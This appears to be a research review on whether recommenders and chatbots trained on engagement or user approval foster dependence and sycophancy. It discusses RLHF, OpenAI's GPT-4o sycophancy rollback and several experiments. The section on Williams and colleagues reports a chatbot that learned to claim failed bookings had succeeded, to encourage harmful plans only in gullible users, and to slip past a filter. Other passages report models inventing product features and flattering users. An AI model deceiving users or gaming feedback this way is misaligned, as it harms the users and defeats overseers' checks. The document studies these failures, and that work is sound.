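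The recommender in the model is a bandit that learns which of four kinds of content the user accepts. Long sessions bring delayed penalties. Users who planned more were less likely to become addicted, but addiction became much more common when the researchers hid the healthy state from users, even among those who gave planning half the weight. The model counts anyone who fails to find the best policy as addicted, which is a very broad definition. Still, the bandit doesn't plan ahead, so a recommender can encourage dependence just by continuing to offer what people accept while they form the habit.

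In a follow-up, *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) add a second module that works against the first. The first earns 1 when a user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when she rejects it. The second earns 1 when she avoids content and loses 1 when she uses the app for too long. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

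When both modules maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive usually became addicted. Replacing one of them with the opposing module reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform. Balanced use was more stable when the engagement module learned slowly, and most stable when both modules learned from every interaction, whichever module had made the recommendation. Livella and colleagues report less addiction without a loss of engagement, but only for simulated users. The opposing module also treats every long session as a problem, which would be wrong for someone following a two-hour lecture.

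Researchers can also look for dependence in usage records. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) adapts an economic model in which past viewing makes further viewing more rewarding. It uses the strength of this effect, *w*, to measure how addicted a group of users is. When *w* is high, building up the habit early helps a system maximise long-run viewing. But a high *w* doesn't prove harm, because someone learning to enjoy opera would show the same pattern.

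### What is known about deployed systems

There is much less evidence that deployed systems influence people in order to get more reward from them later. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. By 2024, Carroll and colleagues could cite documented cases of undesirable influence, namely clickbait in recommenders and flattery by chatbots. Both produce reward almost immediately, so neither shows that a system has learned to change its users for the sake of later reward.

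Real systems have lasting effects on users. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users kept following accounts they had started to follow under X's algorithm after it was switched off, and Allcott and colleagues found that use was habit-forming. Because of effects like these, an objective that favours the long run could reward a system for changing its users. Neither study shows that an algorithm promoted anything because of its effect on users' future behaviour.

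Deployed systems may also learn from too short a period to pick up slow forms of influence. YouTube's ranking system, for example, learned from only a few days of viewing, and a system can't learn a strategy that takes longer to work than the period it learns from. But if managers keep the changes that raise retention in a year-long holdout experiment, they may still select for features that make people dependent, even if they don't intend to.

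A platform could test for this by randomly assigning users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon ranking for six months, then showing both groups the same unpersonalised feed. If the long-horizon group had become more predictable or found it harder to stop, the ranking would have changed the users themselves. The platform would also have to ask those users whether they welcomed the change.

### Whose preferences should count?

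Users' answers might depend on when the platform asked. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to order fast food. The assistant might also satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well.

With some invented numbers, four versions of Alice can each prefer a different policy. Suppose the assistant orders ten meals for her.

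| Version of Alice | When she exists | Salad | Burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-minded | The first four meals | 5 | −5 |
| Tempted | From the fifth meal on, if nobody has soothed her | 1 | 4 |
| Carefree | From the fifth meal on, if the assistant has soothed her over the first four | 0 | 6 |
| Considered | Only if she were calm and fully informed | 3 | 5 for each of the first two, −4 for each further one |

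The assistant can choose from four policies. The next table shows how each version of Alice would score all ten meals, except in the current-self column, where the Alice who eats each meal scores it.

| Policy | Initial self | Current self | Final self | Considered self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten salads | **50** | 26 | 10 | 30 |
| Four salads, then six burgers as she asks for them | −10 | **44** | 28 | 6 |
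| Eight salads, with two burgers after the fourth meal | 30 | 32 | 16 | **34** |
| Soothe her worries and order ten burgers | −50 | 16 | **60** | −22 |

The initial self is the Alice who made the request. A system follows her if it learns her preferences once and then maximises them, which protects her plan but leaves her no room to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that would keep encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start. Following the initial self can even make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial self would push him into poetry and keep him there.

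A recommender that learns from clicks follows the user's preferences at the time. In the example this respects Alice's requests, but only because the example covers just ten meals. Soothing her scores lower over the first four meals but 2 higher on each meal after that, so over more than 24 meals it would have the higher total in this column too.

An objective can let the user's final self judge everything in retrospect. People often understand their choices better afterwards, but this objective gives the system the strongest reason to manipulate the user, because only her satisfaction at the end counts. Alice really is content after eating ten burgers, even though her earlier self would be appalled.

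Alice's considered self avoids these problems if the designer describes it correctly. But nobody can observe that self, so its scores are the designer's judgement of what Alice would want if she were calm and well informed.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every self that Alice could become likes it at least as much as having no assistant. Suppose that without an assistant, she would eat four salads and then six burgers. The tempted Alice prefers that outcome to either of the healthier policies, and the health-minded Alice prefers it to being soothed, so the assistant could do nothing for her.

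They also show that mathematics alone can't settle the matter. In another of their examples, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, to exercise. She hates the nudge, but it energises her, and she is then glad of it. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Most people would object to converting Bob and many would approve of nudging Diana, so the cases must differ in something the numbers don't measure, such as whether the change makes the person's beliefs less accurate.

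### The charge of paternalism

Somebody has to make that judgement, and in practice it is usually the designer. The charge of paternalism runs as follows:

1. A long-run objective accepts discomfort now in return for a later good.
2. The designer defines the later good, by choosing what to measure and when.
3. The user may not share that definition, or may share it and still not want the discomfort today.
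4. Acting against someone's wishes for her own good, by a standard she hasn't accepted, is paternalistic.
5. A system with a long-run objective will therefore sometimes treat its users paternalistically.

The first premise is hard to deny and not objectionable in itself, since people often accept discomfort from coaches and therapists. The second and third premises are disputed, as is whether the system has to act against the user's wishes at all.

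An engagement objective also reflects a designer's choice and may be worse for users, but that doesn't show that a wellbeing objective is acceptable. Anderson and colleagues take the concern seriously. They want a wellbeing mode to be opt-in, and they propose several safeguards.

The first is to use goals that the user has stated, which answers the second premise. If Alice says she wants to lower her blood pressure, the long-term benefit is one she has chosen. But her goals may change, so the system should ask about them again from time to time. It should ask neutrally, because a system that can talk her into a different goal can steer her toward the one that is easiest to satisfy.

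The second is to let the user choose the system's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. Someone who chooses a coach has agreed to some discomfort in advance, which weakens the third premise. But she hasn't agreed to every form of pressure. Anderson and colleagues would have the system start with a nudge and press harder only when more is at stake.

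The third is to explain any pushback briefly, in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence. Alice can reject a reason such as "You asked me to keep you under two takeaways a week, and this would be the third." Giving reasons openly is the clearest difference between a coach and the bar owner with the salted snacks, whose method works only if customers don't notice it.

The last is the right to override the system, change the goal or switch roles. This is the strongest reply, because a system that always gives way in the end doesn't act against anyone's settled wishes. It also has the biggest drawback, because the Alice who overrides the assistant at dinner is the tempted one, whose choices the long-run objective was supposed to correct. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self could likewise override the system.

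Anderson and colleagues concede that letting people opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer them. They want these design choices audited too.

Delaying changes to the goal might preserve most of the benefit. Alice could decide beforehand that any change takes effect the next morning. The assistant would decline to order the third takeaway tonight, but she could still order it herself, and she could drop the goal permanently by morning.

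## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' approval?

An assistant that declines to order Alice's third takeaway will probably annoy her that evening. Most chatbots learn from such immediate reactions, recorded as comparisons between replies or thumbs-up ratings.

### From a choice between two replies to a habit

Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that her boyfriend, Tom, has lost his job and asked her to keep it quiet. She told two friends, he found out, and he is hurt. She asks whether she did anything wrong. The chatbot could reply that she only wanted support and Tom will come round once he calms down. It could also reply that she understandably needed to talk but did break a promise, and might apologise tonight.

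Suppose 70% of the people who compare these two replies choose the agreeable one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict such choices. It typically uses the same formula as PrefRec, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two scores. A 70% preference corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that nobody has rated.

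Next, the chatbot practises. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Designers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, as Jaques and colleagues did to prevent near-nonsense. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy satisfies

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / β),

where the odds are those of the agreeable reply against the apology. If the original chatbot gave the agreeable reply 40% of the time, the trained one gives it 78% of the time when β is 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. Three people in ten preferred the apology, but with a weak penalty almost nobody would be offered it.

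### Why the rating misses later regret

Maya has to rate the advice before she knows how it turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a remedy, treats such a rating as a forecast of the consequences. But the reply itself can change the forecast. Here are some invented figures for Maya.

| | Agreeable reply | Suggested apology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of making up with Tom, as she sees it after reading | 80% | 60% |
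| Actual chance if she follows the advice | 30% | 70% |

She prefers the agreeable reply because it has made her too optimistic. Two weeks later, with Tom gone, she may wish she had apologised. But the training record contains only her question, the two replies and her choice. A million more ratings would only give a more precise estimate of what people like to hear when they choose.

According to *MUSIC* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on longer exchanges, widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single replies or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on these datasets can learn little about how an early reassurance affects the rest of a conversation.

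### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update, released over 24 and 25 April, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

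Changes that look harmless when tested separately can together reverse which reply training favours. Suppose training initially favours Maya's apology by 0.6 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.25 points towards the agreeable reply. Any two of them leave the apology ahead by 0.1, but all three put it behind by 0.15, so training begins to favour the agreeable reply.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not it has improved.

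By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

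OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs ratings, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

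The wider problem continued after the old version was restored. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT from an episode in May 2025. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he reported this, OpenAI sent generic replies, including one that encouraged him to give problematic responses a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down rates only one response, but the harm had come from weeks of them.

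After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many people mourned GPT-4o. Anderson and colleagues cite their complaints that ChatGPT had become cold, the opposite fault from flattery. These users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or familiar style rather than its flattery. But a thumbs-down for coldness looks the same in the data as a thumbs-down for honest criticism, so rewarding approval could bring back the flattery along with the warmth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had already acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people a week.

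### Learning which users to mislead

The GPT-4o update flattered people fairly indiscriminately, but a model that can tell its users apart may learn behavior that is harder to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model talked to these users, learned from their ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

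The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and political questions. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if told. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to do things such as take drugs or steal. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had almost always behaved well in every setting except risky advice.

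In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% in their harmful plans and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from their background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Removing the explicit mention of gullibility did not change the result.

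A chatbot that can identify the users who want flattery gains from flattering them even if they are only one in a hundred, because everyone else gets the same answers as before. If it can't tell users apart, it gains from flattery only when enough of them want it. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, whereas a chatbot that remembers past conversations may know a great deal about its user.

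Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change after training, and none when only 2% of the users in training were susceptible. Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, left the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting largely intact but improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them.

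The study is good evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but none of the ratings came from real people. In the risky-advice setting, the simulated users who took up a harmful behaviour always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two replies long. In trials with up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so these results don't settle whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

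### What agreement does to people in a dispute

For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with real people. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

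Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. All participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much the ratings differed between sycophantic and critical replies.

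| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect in the live chat was smaller but still considerable for one conversation. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying the advice came from an AI reduced it. Of the participants who received critical replies from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic replies.

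Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. They were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Maya might therefore rate the chatbot's advice highly and use it again, even if the advice made her less likely to apologise to Tom.

The comparison exaggerates what a company could achieve by removing sycophancy. For its live chats, the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot told to treat the user's actions as justified with one told to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as support. Nobody had judged who was right in the participants' real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. "Dependence"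 in the title is based on what people said they would do, since the researchers did not check whether they returned.

### How users rate conversations that may disempower them

Anthropic has looked for related harms in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers can rarely tell what someone values from a single transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot creates this potential when it confirms a persecution fantasy, declares a partner "toxic", or writes every message in a courtship and says when to send it.

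The most common severe case, potential distortion of someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. A company that judged its chatbot by the average conversation would mostly be judging it on tasks where this problem is rare.

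The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation did. The ratings depended on whether the user had noticed a problem:

- When the transcript showed that someone had adopted a false belief, ratings were above average. Most of these people still held the belief.
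- When it showed that someone had acted against her values or made a judgment that wasn't her own, ratings were well below average. These transcripts often contained regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages the chatbot wrote.

This is the strongest evidence from real use that ratings fail where a user needs protection most. Users can record regret by returning to the same conversation and giving it a thumbs-down. But someone who is still deceived has no reason to complain, and someone like Maya, whose regret comes two weeks later, has probably closed the chat by then.

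But ratings of whole conversations can't show what people would have thought of a different reply. Someone who asks for a complete script may give it a thumbs-up because it is well written. The people who leave ratings are also a self-selected group. Claude itself made the classifications. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The share of worrying conversations rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the habit of leaving ratings had changed.

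Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would correct for users' tastes. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This reward model was therefore better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not steer the chatbot away from disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

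### Rating advice after its consequences

Waiting months for every rating would keep people from rating too early, but it would make training very slow. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. After a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator then compares the two versions of the service. The rest of the training stays the same. In their experiments, language models also replaced the users and evaluators during training.

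The researchers tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. A purchase scored −1 if the item lacked the required feature and up to 1, depending on the price, if it had the feature. Buying nothing scored 0. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed their actual benefit below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

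Then 200 people used chatbots trained in each way. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
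| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is the best experimental support for any of the proposed fixes. But the participants weren't spending their own money on the televisions, and a missing feature is much easier to simulate than Tom's reaction to an apology.

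Liang and colleagues reply that the simulation can help even if it contains errors. The simulator doesn't see what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making the future sound better. This is partly right. If the simulator puts Maya's chances at 40% without an apology and 60% with one, advice to apologize still gets the better rating, even though both figures are wrong. But if it wrongly predicts that men in Tom's position always come round by themselves, training will teach the chatbot to repeat that mistake to every user. Hindsight also helps only when the outcome reveals the error. A person who leaves a conversation convinced of a conspiracy may look back on it just as fondly a month later.

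### Rewarding the whole conversation

Another approach is to judge replies by how the conversation goes afterwards. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating and rating the conversations that might follow it. *InterMT* (2025), which deals with conversations that include images, describes a simpler alternative in which people compare complete conversations that began with the same question. Either method could penalise a chatbot that reassures Maya six times and never helps her decide what to do.

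It is hard to tell which replies deserve credit for a conversation's score. Suppose a conversation of ten replies scores 0.9 when the average is 0.7. A method that gives every reply the same credit rewards each of them for the extra 0.2, including one that flattered the user. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found a related problem in a coding task. During training, the reward for the whole attempt rose by 0.331, while the average quality of the individual steps fell by 0.097. Coding differs from counselling, but the result suggests that a higher overall reward can hide worse individual steps.

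Simulating the conversation ahead from each reply makes it possible to credit that reply more precisely, but the simulation becomes less reliable the further it runs. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, looking two turns ahead worked best because longer simulations added noise from later replies. Two turns may be enough to show that Maya has become defensive, but not that she has lost her boyfriend.

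*MUSIC* instead changes the training data by creating pairs of conversations that differ in quality throughout, not only in the last reply. Reward models trained on these pairs agreed better with strong language models' judgments of long conversations and did no worse on single replies. But those judgments are based only on the transcript, so a conversation that sounds wise can still score well even if its advice fails.

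To learn about later outcomes such as regret, Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after the conversation, which could include established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after the measures had been validated. Critics argue that the answers would be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could become a form of surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits this. This is a fair answer to the objection about sparse and biased answers, but the privacy objection is harder to answer, because a follow-up about Maya's relationship requires the company to keep a record that she had a problem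 with it.

### A wellbeing mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues ask each provider to offer at least one widely available mode trained for long-term wellbeing, alongside the ordinary chatbot. They accept that immediate preference is a reasonable objective for coding or summarising. The wellbeing mode would include the choice of roles and the safeguards against paternalism, and it would also monitor conversations for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. When Maya asked for the sixth time whether Tom was overreacting, it might point out the repetition and ask whether she would like help deciding what to say to him.

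They also want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same tests after every major update. The GPT-4o episode is a good argument for retesting, since running the same sycophancy tests on both versions could have revealed the change before launch.

Some people would leave training alone and add features such as warnings or reminders to the finished product. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval would keep working against those features. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant gives this argument some support, because it got around a filter meant to correct it. But the filter acted on the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about features added to the finished product.

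The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has built and tested such a mode, and the people who most need it may not choose it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that offering people a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems did not reduce their preference for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. Maya may not choose a more candid mode if she thinks her chatbot is already candid.

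A provider could offer people the candid mode before they have a problem, when candour may appeal to them more than it would in the middle of a quarrel. It could also suggest the mode when a conversation turns to relationships or other personal decisions, where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential disempowerment. Both ideas would be easy to test, but the tests should measure how people fare afterwards as well as how many accept.

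### What the developers' own rules require

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules against cultivating dependence. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and why. It says Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping them find support elsewhere. The constitution compares the right kind of engagement to a trusted friendship, which people return to because it is good for them and not out of compulsion.

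OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. A section the company added in October 2025 also discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. These rules apply to what the model says to users, whereas OpenAI's statement that it doesn't measure success by time spent is about the product's goals.

Less is known about how much the rules affect training. OpenAI says its reward signals include agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the response, but does not say how much each counts. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and to rank possible responses. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often train on material generated from such documents, but human feedback still plays a central role. In training, a rule against fostering reliance may therefore compete with ratings that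 reward reliance.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the update was sycophantic anyway. Whether Anthropic's newer document has worked better is still unknown, because the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied took place before it was published. They have released their instructions for classifying conversations, so Anthropic could repeat the analysis on later models and other companies could run it on their own.

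## Do changed objectives improve wellbeing in practice?

A company can change its rules and reward function without making anyone better off. Researchers have rarely tested in a randomised trial whether a new objective improves users' wellbeing. Most experiments on objectives measure use, as Meta's test of Retentive Relevance did. The first Oralytics trial gave everyone the same reward function, so it could not compare reward functions. Other experiments measure wellbeing but vary something else, such as the topics people discuss with a chatbot.

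### Five feeds designed to reduce hostility

For social media, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a test. Its 9,386 participants, all American adults, installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, a random group saw the platforms' usual feeds and everyone else saw one of five alternatives.

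Participants answered surveys at sign-up, just before the election, and just before the inauguration. The researchers compared the change in answers under each new ranking with the change in the control group. The table gives these differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error.

| New ranking | Polarisation | Experience on the platforms | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 ± 0.037 | −0.025 ± 0.037 | −0.006 ± 0.055 |
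| Does the same, and moves down insults and outrage | −0.042 ± 0.033 | −0.016 ± 0.037 | +0.003 ± 0.053 |
| Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | −0.020 ± 0.037 | −0.064 ± 0.033 | +0.013 ± 0.055 |
| Replaces political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | −0.011 ± 0.035 | −0.010 ± 0.035 | −0.013 ± 0.055 |
| Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 ± 0.033 | −0.068 ± 0.035 | −0.016 ± 0.055 |
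| All five together | −0.027 ± 0.024 | −0.038 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.037 |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel about their own party's supporters than about the other party's. The average gap was about 40 points on a 100-point scale, and the new rankings narrowed it by about 1.5. This reduction is small, but the gap in the United States has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year.

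The experience measure combines four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, saw something that affected them badly, or saw something they thought bad for the world. By this measure the new feeds were slightly worse than the old ones, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation most and also worsened people's experience most. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, suggests that news about the other party may simply be somewhat dispiriting. The team also couldn't test the rankings on users and improve them first, as a company would.

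Stray and colleagues report that time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. These small changes amount to about 6% to 11%, because the extension recorded only use on a computer, which averaged less than nine minutes a day across the three sites. The figures are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they are almost identical to those for the first two rankings alone, so they may describe only those two. The ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties instead cut use of X by half a minute a day.

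Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can be better for society without reducing engagement. That seems fair for the sites and rankings where use did not fall. But people did not reliably have better experiences with the rankings they used more. On X, for example, the stereotype-defying ranking raised use by 0.36 minutes a day, but people who had it reported clearly worse experiences across the three sites.

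### What effect on wellbeing could the researchers have missed?

The researchers measured wellbeing with the World Health Organization's five-question index, on which people report how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, well rested and interested in daily life. The combined estimate of the effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the true effect.

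An estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.037. To have an 80% chance of producing an estimate that large, the true effect has to be bigger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.019 ≈ 0.053.

Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05. If the true effect had been 0.03, about the size of the effect on polarisation, the researchers testing the new feeds would have had roughly a one in three chance of detecting it. They were therefore likely to miss the effect even if the new feeds had improved wellbeing as much as ranking changes usually can.

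The result rules out large effects on average wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for the new feeds' effect runs from a drop of about 0.040 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.034. A gain of 0.034 would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

Those limits apply to the feeds that the extension could reach. Participants still saw the ordinary rankings on their phones, where most people use social media. If half of their scrolling was on phones, and the effect is proportional to the share of posts that a ranking controls, changing the ranking on every device could double the effect, giving a range of about −0.08 to +0.07. A platform that adopted one of these rankings for everyone would also change what people post, which might increase the effect further.

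Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about seven times as many survey answers, which would be hard to collect from outside a platform. The team had already screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, but only 3,739 participants completed the last survey because so many others removed the extension or ignored the surveys. A platform could survey seven times as many users within a few days.

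None of the five rankings was designed to improve wellbeing. Four were meant to reduce polarisation, and the fifth was meant to increase knowledge of the news but did not detectably do so. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X's feed, which found no significant effect on life satisfaction, also didn't test such a ranking. It compared the ordinary ranking with chronological order. The two null results are a reason to doubt that feeds have large average effects on wellbeing over a few months, but they are much weaker evidence about what a ranking designed for wellbeing could do.

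### Recommending what people would like to choose

One experiment changed the objective in the direction the two-selves model suggests. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders and randomly assigned 6,488 people to one or the other. One recommender fitted its suggestions to people's actual preferences, meaning what they tend to pick, and the other to their ideal preferences, meaning what they wish they picked.

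People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on their ideals than on those from the other recommender, but they felt better off and were more inclined to say their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, and were more likely to say they would use it again and to think the company had their interests at heart.

This is good evidence that the choice of objective matters to users, because only the objective differed. It shows less about wellbeing. A person who has just received suggestions that match her ideals may feel her time was well spent and still go back to celebrity news tomorrow. Feeling better off after using a service is close to being satisfied with it, and the researchers did not follow people for months to see whether their lives had changed. A stated intention to return is also weaker evidence than an actual return.

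A person's ideal can also be wrong, such as a plan to read about pensions instead of watching comedians. A longer experiment could check for this by letting people use both recommenders and asking them again after a month which one they preferred.

### When a short test and a long test disagree

Platforms have occasionally run tests long enough to see the initial result reverse. The best-known cases are out of date because the companies have changed their rankings many times since. Outsiders know of these cases mainly through executives, journalists and leaked documents. Cunningham and colleagues collected the first three cases in the table.

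| Change | First result | Later result | Who told the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2012 YouTube moved from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time | Clicks fell | More people kept coming back | A YouTube executive |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down after three weeks | It recovered within three months and then rose | The same executive, quoted in a business book |
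| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | Impressions were up after a month | Activity was lower after two years | A leaked document for the first result, a journalist's book for the second |
| In 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" | The company expected people to spend less time on the site | Its own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage | Public statements, then leaked documents |

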